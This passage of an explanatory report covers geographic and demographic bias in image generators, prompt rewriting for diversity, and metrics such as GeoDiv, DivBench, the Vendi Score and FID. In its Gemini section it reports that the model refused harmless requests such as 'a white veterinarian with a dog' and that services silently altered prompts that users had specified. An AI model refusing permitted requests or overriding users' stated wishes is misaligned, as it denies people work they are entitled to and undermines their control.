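If the remaining 1% of Egyptian houses were concrete, H would be −(0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.01) = 0.056, and e^H would be 1.058. The score would be 0.058 / 5, or about 0.01. For the British houses, the score depends on how the other 12% split. It would be 0.09 if they were all stone and 0.15 if they were spread evenly over the five other materials. Both countries are therefore close to the bottom of the scale. The overall object score for a country's houses is the average over all the questions, including whether the roof is flat or sloped and whether there is a chimney.

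The score measures variety within a country, so it would be just as low if the model drew brick houses in every country. To compare countries, Basu and colleagues calculated how far apart the answers for each one were. Egypt's houses stood out for their stone walls and bare ground.

A perfect score would require equal numbers of brick, glass and metal houses, which no country has, so real photographs give a fairer standard. The researchers applied the same questions to GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects from around the world. The photographs scored 0.60 for objects and 0.42 for backgrounds, while the generated pictures averaged 0.44 and 0.31. The largest gap was in condition, where the photographs scored 0.61 and the generated pictures 0.34. The photographs were only slightly more varied in wealth, so the evidence that models show too narrow a range of wealth within a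 country is weaker.

A high score doesn't mean a set of images is realistic either. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.85 for Indonesian cars, compared with 0.49 for real photographs, partly because it drew many old and battered vehicles. The photographs mostly showed ordinary mid-range cars.

### How well the ratings match human judgement

Basu and colleagues had three people answer 240 questions about objects and backgrounds, and Gemini agreed with the majority 86% of the time. They also recruited three people from each of 14 countries to rate wealth and condition in 40 pictures of their own country. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the pictures in the same order, averaged 0.76 for wealth and 0.69 for condition. The lowest correlation was 0.37, for condition in pictures of the UK.

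This check does not test the most important point, which is whether Gemini rates pictures of different countries, such as India and Japan, by the same standard. Each group of raters saw only pictures of its own country, so the study shows only that Gemini can distinguish richer scenes from poorer ones within a country. If Gemini rated every Indian picture one point too low, the correlation would stay the same. The researchers also found no raters for Nigeria, one of the countries with the lowest ratings.

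The scores are otherwise fairly stable. New sets of pictures of Indian houses changed the overall score by only about 0.02. However, when prompts such as "a photo of a house in Egypt" were reworded as "a house located in Egypt", the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.80 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 but only 0.45 for FLUX.1.

### Which countries look poor, and which look uniform

Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia had the lowest ratings, averaging 2.31 for wealth and 3.34 for condition. Pictures of Japan, the UAE and the UK had the highest, averaging 3.53 and 4.30. These countries differ in wealth, so some gap is expected, but GeoDiv does not measure how large it should be. The differences in detail are harder to defend. The road was dirt or gravel in 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria and paved in 85% of those from the US. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, every stove in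 India, Nigeria and Egypt had a single burner, while every stove in the US and the UK had several burners.

The countries that look poor in the generated images are not always the ones with the least variety. Averaged over all four aspects, India had the least variety (0.337), but Japan (0.362), the UK (0.365) and the US (0.368) came next. Egypt had the most, at 0.411. Many of the countries in between scored too close together for their order to mean much.

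The choice of model can matter more than the country, as the ratings for Nigerian houses show:

| Model | Wealth, Nigerian houses | Condition, Nigerian houses | Overall variety, all countries and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.74 | 2.02 | 0.425 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2.18 | 3.81 | 0.366 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 4.15 | 4.99 | 0.315 |

Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated run-down rural houses, while FLUX.1 generated large houses with porches and neat lawns that looked much the same for India, the UK and the US. FLUX.1 had largely replaced a stereotyped house with a homogenised one, which a comparison of wealth alone would miss. It still tended to show Nigerian and Egyptian cars on unpaved ground.

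### When a local detail becomes a stereotype

When Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, gave Google's Gemini a prompt like "a birthday party in Ireland", it added leprechaun hats, shamrocks and Irish flags. Such a prompt can mean a party held in Ireland or one that looks Irish, and one Irish evaluator thought Gemini had treated it as a request for an Irish-themed party.

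In GeoDiv, about 96% of the real photographs of cooking pots were taken indoors, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 put 99% of its pots outdoors and FLUX.1 put 43% there. A pot in a modern kitchen could be almost anywhere, so the generators may add outdoor scenery to make a picture recognisable as Nigeria or Japan. Basu and colleagues also had Gemini rate how strongly pictures displayed a country's culture, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the six countries where its ratings agreed reasonably well with people's, real photographs averaged 1.87, while the averages for three of the generators were higher, ranging from 2.66 to 3.28.

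What people consider typical of a region depends partly on whether they live there. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected over 65,000 judgements from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia for *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*. Locals often accepted plain objects, such as a bag without a traditional pattern, as typical of their region, while outsiders were more likely to choose stereotypes, including rural scenes with rudimentary buildings for Africa and Southeast Asia. A common automatic score for how well a picture matches a region's name also favoured stereotypes, and tended to be higher for generated pictures of those two regions than for real photographs. Developers who use this score to improve a model could therefore make its stereotypes worse.

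People also disagree about whether a stereotype is harmful. Kiden and colleagues had small groups from eight countries judge 312 Gemini pictures of their own countries. The groups found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and called about half of those demeaning. The Swiss group saw stereotypes in every picture but called none demeaning, because they matched the idealised image that Switzerland promotes to tourists. The Ugandan group called 60% demeaning. Gemini showed rural poverty even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital, and one evaluator feared that such pictures would put visitors off. Each group had only three or four people, so one person's view can change a percentage considerably. For example, the Nigerian group called only 3% of pictures demeaning, but its one woman objected to pictures that the two men liked.

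A detail is more likely to be a stereotype if it appears regardless of the picture's subject. Mountains help a viewer recognise a Swiss ski resort, for example, but there is no particular reason to include them in a picture of a Swiss police station. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied the expanded prompts that DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 write before generating an image. They used 280 everyday situations, from living rooms to policing, and identified the words that set each country apart. For Switzerland and the Nordic countries, 77% to 96% of the expanded prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words, such as "alpine", "chalet" or "snow". Egypt's distinctive words included "pyramid" and "sphinx". The prompts for the US were the closest to those written when no country was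 named, so the systems' default seems to be closest to an American setting.

### Who photographs a country

Even a model that reproduces its training pictures faithfully can misrepresent a country, because people photograph some places far more than others. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) examined three widely used collections of training pictures with English captions, covering 20 common subjects such as houses and flags. It used a language model to work out each picture's country from place names in the caption. Of the pictures whose country could be identified, 48% came from the US, the UK and Canada, 3.8% from all of Africa and 1.8% from all of South America. A country's share of the pictures was strongly correlated with the size of its economy (0.82).

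Language accounts for part of this, as South America's share was 26.4% among pictures with Spanish captions. The method also misses pictures whose captions name no place. People may be more likely to name a place when it is the point of the picture, as with a landmark or a holiday. If so, a model would learn to associate the country's name mainly with such scenes.

*Flickr Africa* (Naggita, LaChance and Xiang, 2023) studied pictures with location data on Flickr, a photo-sharing site that has supplied images for several major training collections. Foreigners had taken most of the African pictures, whereas locals had taken most of those from the European countries used for comparison. The study classified photographers by the home location in their profiles, which could misclassify an emigrant on a visit home. It did not find that photographers had concentrated on the poorest areas, since most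 pictures came from places of middling wealth for their country.

More photographs would not necessarily solve the problem. In the study of captions, countries with more pictures had only moderately more varied ones.

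## Rewriting prompts to add diversity, and the Gemini failure of 2024

A company that wants its image generator to draw a wider range of people can retrain the model, which is expensive, or rewrite users' prompts before they reach it. For example, when a user types "a doctor", a program on the company's servers sends the request to a language model, along with written instructions. The language model returns a longer description, such as "a South Asian woman in her fifties, working as a doctor in a busy clinic", and the image generator receives only that description.

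The effect on a group's share is easy to calculate. Suppose a model draws women in a share d of its pictures for a prompt, and always draws a woman when the prompt asks for one. If the service adds "female" to a share f of the requests and leaves the others alone, the new share of women is

f + (1 − f) × d

If d is 10%, adding the word to 44% of requests raises the share of images to 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.10, or about half. The company pays for one extra call to a language model. The method doesn't change the image generator, so it works with any generator that accepts text, including one rented from another company.

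The service has to decide whether a prompt leaves race or gender open and, if so, what to add to it. Companies have had trouble with both decisions.

### From DALL·E 2 to DALL·E 3

In July 2022, OpenAI introduced a technique to make DALL·E 2's images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

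The announcement said the technique was applied "at the system level" but did not explain how it worked. Some users noticed it anyway. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum that month from someone making storyboards, whose characters changed ethnicity between pictures.

With DALL·E 3, in October 2023, OpenAI described the rewriting openly and used it for many more purposes. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4, the language model then behind ChatGPT, expanded vague requests into detailed prompts to make the pictures more compelling. It also removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. After an early trial in which the people pictured were mostly white, young and female, OpenAI tuned GPT-4's instructions so that it would describe a more diverse range of people.

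OpenAI scored several versions of the system on how closely the rewritten prompts matched the behaviour it wanted. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. The untuned instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Having a second language model revise the result raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, a fairly weak form of the correction, because a second revision would have made the system slower and more complex.

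The added words sometimes changed more than OpenAI intended. In one example, adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park also changed the blurred scenery behind him. In another, describing a guitarist as Asian gave the violinist next to him a similar appearance, although the prompt didn't specify her ethnicity. Describing him as African did not have this effect. The result of a request involving tiny potato kings included a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled white woman among the potato citizens.

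What to add to prompts was also contentious. Popular AI recounts that Derek Leben extracted a set of GPT-4's instructions in December 2023. These required GPT-4 to state the gender and ancestry of the people in a picture and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". Leben and Vincent Conitzer reported that the rule was gone a month later. In January 2024, a developer who had asked for a child named Kate cooking with her friends complained that the rewritten prompt labelled the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. Giving ancestries equal probability ignores where a scene takes place, and OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its choices might not match the population of any particular culture or region.

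### Google stops Gemini from drawing people

Google added the generation of pictures of people to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google paused the feature on 22 February.

The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, published the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google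 intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

Raghavan refers only to "tuning", which could mean rewriting prompts, further training or both. A rule like the one OpenAI announced for DALL·E 2 could produce such pictures. A prompt such as "a German soldier in 1943" contains no word for race, so a program that checks only for such words would treat race as unspecified. It would need knowledge of history to recognise that the setting makes some depictions wrong.

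The refusals were a different fault. Raghavan gives "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a request that Gemini should follow exactly. The prompt states the person's race, so the service doesn't have to choose one.

Google promised to improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on, but Raghavan did not say how Google would fix it. Google's models now generate images of people again, including the model in Balestrio's audit, which generated mostly images of women.

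### Scoring too little variety and too much

An audit that tests only prompts that leave race and gender open, such as "a doctor", would not detect that a system also draws female popes. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced DivBench, a set of 60 short descriptions of people. Twenty leave race and gender open, such as "farmer" and "CEO", 20 fix the gender, such as "pope" and "actress", and 20 fix the race, such as "samurai" and "Maasai person". The researchers checked the fixed attributes against sources such as Wikipedia and Wikidata.

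They generated 100 pictures for each description. Llava, a model that answers questions about images, labelled the people as female or male and as African, East Asian, Indian or Western. Friedrich and colleagues then compared the labels that appeared with the labels that the description allows:

- Precision = correct labels / labels that appeared
- Recall = correct labels / labels allowed
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

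Low precision means that the model added variety where the prompt rules it out, which the researchers call over-diversification. Low recall means that the model left out people it could have shown. Suppose a model draws only male farmers, but draws both male and female popes:

| Prompt | Genders allowed | Genders drawn | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Female, male | Male | 1/1 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.67 |
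| Pope | Male | Female, male | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/1 = 1 | 0.67 |

F1 treats the two errors as equally bad, which is a value judgement. A user might mind a female pope much more than a lack of female farmers, or the reverse. The formulas also measure which groups appear, not how often each one does. Taken literally, they would give full recall to a set with 99 male farmers and one female farmer, and would halve the precision if a single pope were mislabelled as female.

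Nearly all of the nine models tested had high precision, meaning they rarely added variety where it didn't belong. Recall differed much more. Stable Diffusion, Flux, Imagen 3 and DALL·E 3 all left out many of the people they could have shown. Adobe Firefly had the highest recall and F1, but also the lowest precision. The usual fault in 2025 was therefore still too little variety, and the Gemini failure was the exception.

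Friedrich and colleagues also tried three remedies on Stable Diffusion 3.5. One steered each picture towards a randomly chosen gender and race, whatever the prompt. This added variety but lowered precision, because it varied popes as well as CEOs. For the other two, the researchers first used the language model Llama 3 to determine which attributes each description allows. They had it complete a sentence about the person's face several times and took the majority answer. One remedy then used the result to steer the picture, and the other used it to rewrite the prompt.

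Rewriting with this check scored best on precision, recall and F1, ahead of Firefly and unmodified Stable Diffusion. This is good evidence that a service can add variety without repeating Google's mistake, at least for short descriptions of well-documented groups. Longer prompts, where a date or place may supply the context, would be a harder test.

Some of the benchmark's answers are debatable. It counts the president of the United States as male because no woman has held the office. That is right for a historical picture, but a novelist illustrating a story set in 2060 could reasonably want a woman. A language model could not tell from the prompt alone which picture the user wants, even with perfect knowledge of history.

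### When "diverse" gives the same person every time

A service or user can ask for diversity without naming a particular race or gender. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) compared neutral prompts such as "A CEO in an office" with versions that added diversity instructions. They generated ten pictures for each combination of five models and five jobs, and people labelled the results as Asian, Black or White and as female or male.

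Some models went from one extreme to the other:

| Model and job | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4, CEO | 100% White | 89% Asian, 11% Black |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, nurse | 100% White | 100% Black |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, teacher | 100% White | 100% Asian |
| Grok-2, software engineer | 0% women | 100% women |

The effect was smaller in other cases. Flux's software engineers went from 70% White and 30% Asian to equal thirds, while the racial mix of DALL·E 3's athletes did not change. The percentages are imprecise because each cell had only ten pictures and people outside the three racial categories were excluded, but a change from all White to all Black is too large to be chance.

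A probable reason is that diversity is a property of a set of pictures, while the model generates each picture without any record of the others. If adding "diverse" to a prompt makes a Black nurse the most likely result, it does so every time, and the pictures are as homogenised as before. A service can avoid this by choosing an attribute at random for each picture and adding it to the prompt, as AlDahoul and colleagues did with GPT-4.

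### Fewer stereotypes, but vaguer pictures

Besides race and gender, stereotypes can involve clothes, props and settings. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, tested whether rewriting prompts can remove these too. They used 100 prompts, of which 34 named a nationality, 33 named a job and 33 used an adjective such as "beautiful" or "rude". DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI's Core model each produced four pictures per prompt.

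To score the images, the researchers wrote a list of yes-or-no questions for each type of prompt. The list for jobs has nine questions, such as whether the images reinforce a negative stereotype about gender, age or attire in the profession. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that can examine images, answered the questions. The Social Stereotype Index is the share answered yes, so three out of nine gives 0.33.

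GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts under instructions to reduce stereotypes while keeping the original meaning, and the same three models drew new pictures.

| Type of prompt | Index before | Index after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 61% |
| Job | 0.35 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Adjective | 0.37 | 0.18 | 51% |

DALL·E 3 started at about the same level as the other two models, even though OpenAI was probably already rewriting users' prompts. The rewriting therefore seems to have done little to reduce stereotypes in this broader sense.

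The falls are large, but GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and judged the results, which could favour pictures that fit its own standard of neutrality. Two of the researchers, rather than outside judges, checked its answers for 90 sets of pictures and agreed with about 88% of them.

The index also says nothing about variety, and the pictures themselves give a less favourable impression than the scores:

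- For "a Bangladeshi person", the original pictures often showed markets and rural settings. The rewritten prompt asked for "a confident Bangladeshi person standing in an urban environment, dressed smartly", and the new pictures showed cityscapes, social events and offices. Four pictures from that prompt may be less stereotyped, but they still cover a narrow part of life in Bangladesh.
- "A musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, who had moved from a studio to a public concert. The dietitians were still all women. Rewriting had changed the setting more than the person.
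- "A furious person" produced people of more races, but all of them were men.

Some of the new images didn't fit the request. For "a felon", the index fell from 0.77 to 0.33, but Barve and colleagues acknowledge that the new images seem to depart from the subject. The rewritten prompts also often produced groups, apparently to show diversity, which is a poor response to a request for a picture of one person, such as a CEO.

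The researchers then interviewed 17 people in the United States. They described or sketched what they expected from a prompt before seeing any pictures, and learned only at the end that the pictures were AI-generated. Stereotyped pictures often matched their expectations better. One participant said dark skin, a beard and certain clothes would be enough for them to accept someone as Bangladeshi, though they were unsure what Bangladeshi people look like and had been thinking of Indian friends.

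In 153 comparisons between original and rewritten sets, participants preferred the rewritten set 72 times and the original 66 times, with no clear preference in the other 15. This difference is far too small to show that people prefer either kind. A picture can also match people's expectations without being accurate. Hall and colleagues found that outsiders were more likely than locals to choose stereotyped images of a region, and most participants here were outsiders to most of the nationalities in the prompts.

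Opinions could also shift during an interview. One participant thought the original pictures of "a beautiful person", mostly light-skinned women with Western features, fitted their idea of beauty. After seeing the more varied set, they called it better because of its range of ethnicities, genders and clothes.

### What services do now

Prompt rewriting is still common in late 2026. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, states that the main language model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance" when it calls the image tool. Developers can read the result in the revised_prompt field. In xAI's equivalent tool, the chat model writes the image prompt. For developers who already have an exact prompt, xAI's *Image generation* recommends a separate service that offers more direct control. Urman and colleagues found that Google's Imagen 4 also expands prompts.

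Microsoft gave its DALL·E 3 customers less choice. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, they could not turn off or customise the rewriting, and the company retired the model in March 2026. Rewriting can make many choices for the user even when the prompt doesn't mention people. In Microsoft's example, the six-word prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" grew to more than 80 words, with a setting sun, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier.

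These guides show that services rewrite prompts, but not whether they still add race or gender. According to Popular AI's summary, OpenAI's March 2025 system card set the goal of showing a broader range of people while following users' stated preferences. OpenAI's published safety tests for ChatGPT Images 2.5 don't cover whether the product adds race or gender to prompts. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the documentation how it handles prompts such as "a firefighter" or "a pope".

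### Excluded by default or overruled in secret

Supporters of rewriting prompts to add diversity argue that a model's defaults exclude people, for example when it nearly always draws an engineer as a man unless the user asks for a woman. The best reply is that any user can ask for one, and that a company which changes the default only replaces one arbitrary mix with another.

The reply works for a user who has a particular person in mind. It is weaker for someone who needs a picture of any engineer for a school poster, because a single picture can look plausible and the skew is visible only across many posters. The people who see the posters had no say in the prompt, and experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that skewed pictures can influence viewers, at least briefly.

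Opponents object that hidden edits override the user. The best reply is that a company's earlier decisions shape the image even when its service passes on a prompt such as "a firefighter" unchanged. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the training data created or amplified the model's biases towards certain demographics. Women were overrepresented among the sexual images that the filters removed, and OpenAI later loosened some filters for DALL·E 3, partly to reduce the resulting bias against generating images of women.

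That is a good answer for prompts that don't specify who the person is, but it does not justify changing what a user has specified. Popular AI reports that in September 2025 an Adobe Firefly user complained of unwanted demographic mixtures in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. One complaint is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Firefly's low precision on DivBench.

Rewriting can also make it harder for people who know exactly what they want to get it. Popular AI describes a study, summarised by Microsoft Research, in which 1,891 participants wrote prompts to reproduce a target image. Automatic rewriting cut DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 by 58%. That figure covers all kinds of rewriting, so it doesn't show how much harm diversity edits do. The researchers also found that rewriting helped with some tasks.

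Showing users the rewritten prompt would deal with the secrecy, and checking the context before rewriting would prevent most images of female popes. Neither change would fully satisfy the developer who wrote about Kate and her friends and asked whether the children's ethnicity could stay unspecified. A realistic picture has to give each child particular facial features, even if the text leaves ethnicity out.

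## Measuring variety in pictures of everyday things

Researchers who audit pictures of people can count them by apparent race or gender, but pictures of objects have no such standard categories. Eight pictures of an apple can differ in colour, size, lighting, background and camera angle, and a set that varies a lot in one of these may hardly vary in another. To measure variety, researchers therefore have to decide which features should vary and how to turn the differences into a number.

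### Diverse in what respect?

In November 2025, Albuquerque and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested how well people judge variety before asking them to compare image generators. They made ten groups of pictures with known answers. The flower group had a set of roses in eight colours, a set of eight kinds of flower that were all red, and a set of eight kinds in different colours. In terms of colour, the roses and the mixed set are both more diverse than the red flowers. Other groups combined animals with backgrounds, chairs with materials and buildings with styles.

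Participants saw two sets of pictures side by side and could choose the left set, the right set, "equally diverse" or "unable to answer". When the question didn't name an attribute, they gave the intended answer for 30% of comparisons between sets of four and 26.7% between sets of eight, which is no better than guessing. Naming the attribute raised accuracy to 82.5% for sets of four but only 53.3% for sets of eight, probably because eight pictures are harder to keep track of. When participants also had to count the different colours, materials or backgrounds in each set, accuracy for sets of eight rose to 77.9%.

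People could see variety and still score low, because the question had no single right answer until it specified an attribute. Someone asked only which set is more diverse could reasonably choose eight kinds of red flower over eight roses. Surveys that ask about diversity in general are therefore hard to interpret.

The reference answers were also sometimes wrong. In a set of chairs meant to be diverse, every participant counted only three or four kinds. Some of the chairs looked much the same, even though the prompts had specified different materials.

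Counting also misses part of what people mean by variety. Seven red apples and one green one show two colours, and so do four of each, but the even split is more varied. GeoDiv's effective number would be 1.46 for the uneven set and 2 for the even one. Neither method accounts for the fact that red and green differ more than two shades of red do. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) separate diversity into the number of categories, how evenly the items are spread across them, and how different the categories are.

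### Five models compared

For the main study, a language model proposed everyday subjects and an attribute for each, such as the colour of an apple, the species of a tree or the material of a coffee cup. Albuquerque and colleagues removed five pairs that would be hard to judge, leaving 86, none of which involved people. Five models generated 20 pictures for each prompt: Google's Muse 2.2, Imagen 2.5 and Imagen 3, OpenAI's DALL·E 3, and Flux 1.1 from Black Forest Labs.

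Twenty annotators compared sets of eight pictures using the counting step, and made 24,591 judgements, including those in the trial runs. They agreed closely, with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, above 0.8 in every case.

The researchers compared two models by checking which was more diverse for each subject and counting the wins. Two equally diverse models should each win about half the time. With 86 subjects and no ties, a model needs at least 53 wins for the difference to be statistically significant.

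Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest, and no other model was significantly more diverse than either. DALL·E 3 was significantly more diverse than Imagen 2.5 but not than any other model. Muse 2.2 and Imagen 2.5 were not significantly more diverse than any model. The three Google models had the same average score (0.959 out of 1) on an automatic test of prompt alignment, so Imagen 3's variety did not come from following the prompt less closely. Imagen 3 was more diverse than the older Imagen 2.5, whereas *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil and colleagues, 2024) reports that newer versions of Stable Diffusion were less diverse than older ones.

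The ranking is weak evidence about the image generators people use in late 2026, because all five models date from 2024 or earlier. Three of them are also Google's own. Counting wins puts the models in order but doesn't measure how much they differ. A model that draws apples in five colours gets the same win against one that uses four colours as against one that draws only red apples. Each subject also had only one attribute, so a model could win on the colour of apples while putting every apple on the same wooden table.

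### The Vendi Score

Collecting human judgements on this scale is slow and expensive, so researchers often use automatic scores. One of the most widely used is the Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted from a formula in ecology. Ecologists use the formula to calculate the effective number of species in a forest, and GeoDiv uses it to calculate the effective number of answers. Pictures don't have ready-made categories like species, so the Vendi Score is calculated from how similar the pictures are to each other.

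1. A program calculates the similarity of every pair of pictures, usually the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It puts the results in a square table with one row and one column for each picture. Each picture has a similarity of 1 to itself.
2. It divides every entry by the number of pictures, n.
3. It calculates the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These are n numbers that add up to 1. Each can be thought of as the share of the set that belongs to one independent pattern. If the pictures fall into separate groups of identical pictures, the eigenvalues above zero are simply the groups' shares.
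4. The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where any eigenvalue of zero adds nothing to the sum.

This is the ecologists' formula with eigenvalues in place of each species' share. For four pictures, it gives these results:

| Four pictures | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs that have nothing in common | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All completely unlike | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |
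| Similarity of 0.5 between every pair | 0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 2.93 |

If every pair among four pictures has the same similarity s, one eigenvalue is (1 + 3s)/4 and the other three are (1 − s)/4. With s = 0.5, these are 0.625 and 0.125. The sum is −(0.625 × ln 0.625 + 3 × 0.125 × ln 0.125) = 1.074, and e^1.074 is 2.93.

The Vendi Score can detect duplicates that average similarity hides. Suppose a set of four pictures consists of two identical pairs. Its average similarity is 1/3, because two of the six possible pairings score 1 and the other four score 0, and its Vendi Score is 2. Four different pictures with a similarity of 1/3 between every pair have the same average but a Vendi Score of 3.46. Friedman and Dieng found that one program for generating molecules ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi Score, because it produced clusters of identical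 or nearly identical molecules.

However, pictures of random noise can get a very high Vendi Score, because it compares pictures only with others in the same set. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend using it together with a measure of quality.

The score also depends on the embeddings. If the embeddings of any two apples have a similarity of 0.8, a set of four will score only 1.8, even if the apples are red, green, yellow and brown. When Friedman and Dieng analysed photographs of cats, embeddings from an image classifier captured differences between breeds, while a comparison of raw pixels captured differences in lightness and colour.

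### How often the score agrees with people

Albuquerque and colleagues checked the Vendi Score against their annotators' judgements, excluding comparisons the annotators had called a tie. The score matched the annotators' choice of set about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to about 80% when the annotators' counts for the two sets differed by more than four, for example seven colours in one set and two in the other. These comparisons made up about 24% of the total.

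The score was also poor at detecting ties, meaning pairs of equally diverse sets. The two scores in a tied pair should be closer together than those in an untied pair. But if a researcher picked one tied and one untied pair at random, the tied pair would have the closer scores less than 60% of the time, whichever embeddings the score used.

The embeddings are probably the main reason for the errors. Some of the networks accept a question along with the picture, so the researchers could ask about the relevant attribute, such as the colour of the apple. This was not consistently better than asking where the Eiffel Tower is, which suggests that the question had little effect on the embeddings.

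Inception, an older network trained to sort photographs into categories, was among the best at measuring variety in the five models' pictures, where low variety usually meant near-identical pictures. It did poorly on the groups with known answers, in which the same animal might appear against different backgrounds. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) proposes a newer approach, measuring similarity for a named attribute, which *T-DIG* (2026) uses when calculating the Vendi Score.

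Errors in single comparisons matter less when a researcher combines many comparisons. Over all the subjects combined, when the human ranking showed a significant difference between two models, the Vendi Score never put them in the opposite order. It is therefore much safer for comparing models over dozens of prompts than for deciding which of two sets of eight pictures is more varied.

Asking an AI model to look at the pictures and count may work better than comparing embeddings. When its instructions named the attribute and told it to count, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model Basu and colleagues used in GeoDiv, judged the groups with known answers more accurately than people did. This result is promising, but it comes from only ten groups.

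### Why FID mixes quality with variety

Papers on image generators often report the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. It compares a large set of generated pictures with a large set of real photographs. The Inception network turns each picture into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. For each set, a program calculates the average embedding, μ, and a table, Σ, of how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The formula is

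FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½)

where r stands for real, g stands for generated and Tr adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. Lower is better, and two sets with the same averages and the same variation score 0.

The problem is easier to see if each embedding has just one number. The formula then becomes (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real photographs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3:

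| Generator | Average | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly, but too uniform | 0 | 1 | 0² + 2² = 4 |
| As varied as the photographs, but off-centre | 2 | 3 | 2² + 0² = 4 |

Two image generators can have opposite faults and almost the same Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) tested several settings of StyleGAN, an older type of generator that draws faces without a prompt. Two of the settings had almost equal FIDs, although one produced good faces with moderate variety and the other produced very varied faces that were nearly all of low quality.

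A generator can also get a good FID while missing most of the variety in a subject. Photographs of lemons don't differ much, so a generator that draws them all alike adds little to the distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found this for lemons and broccoli drawn by another older generator, BigGAN.

A difference in subject matter can raise FID too. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) examined why Stable Diffusion 1.5 gets a worse FID with more denoising steps, although a model trained to predict people's preferences rates the individual pictures higher. They split the distance into separate directions and matched these to recognisable features of the pictures. About two thirds of the increase came from a single direction, from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject. The photographs used for comparison were fairly cluttered, and the generated pictures became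 simpler on average with more steps.

The same method can detect a lack of variety that barely affects the total FID. In one direction, related to brightness, weather and whether a scene is indoors, the generated pictures had the same average as the photographs but only 56% of their variance. This direction made up just 3.8% of the FID, so a developer who looked only at the total could easily miss the lack of variety.

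Recall, which is meant to measure variety separately from quality, is the share of real photographs that resemble something the generator draws. (In DivBench, it meant the share of permitted groups that appear.) Kynkäänniemi and colleagues draw a sphere around the embedding of each generated picture, just large enough to reach its third-nearest generated neighbour. Recall is then the share of real photographs that fall inside at least one sphere. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around the real photographs. A generator that draws the same realistic lemon every time has high precision and very low recall.

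Recall can also overstate variety, because one strange picture far from the others gets a huge sphere that may take in many photographs the generator could never produce. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposed an alternative called coverage. In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested recall, coverage and four other measures of variety on simple artificial data, and every one failed many of the checks. The artificial data make the faults easy to identify, but don't show how often they change a result in practice.

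### One metaphor in several styles

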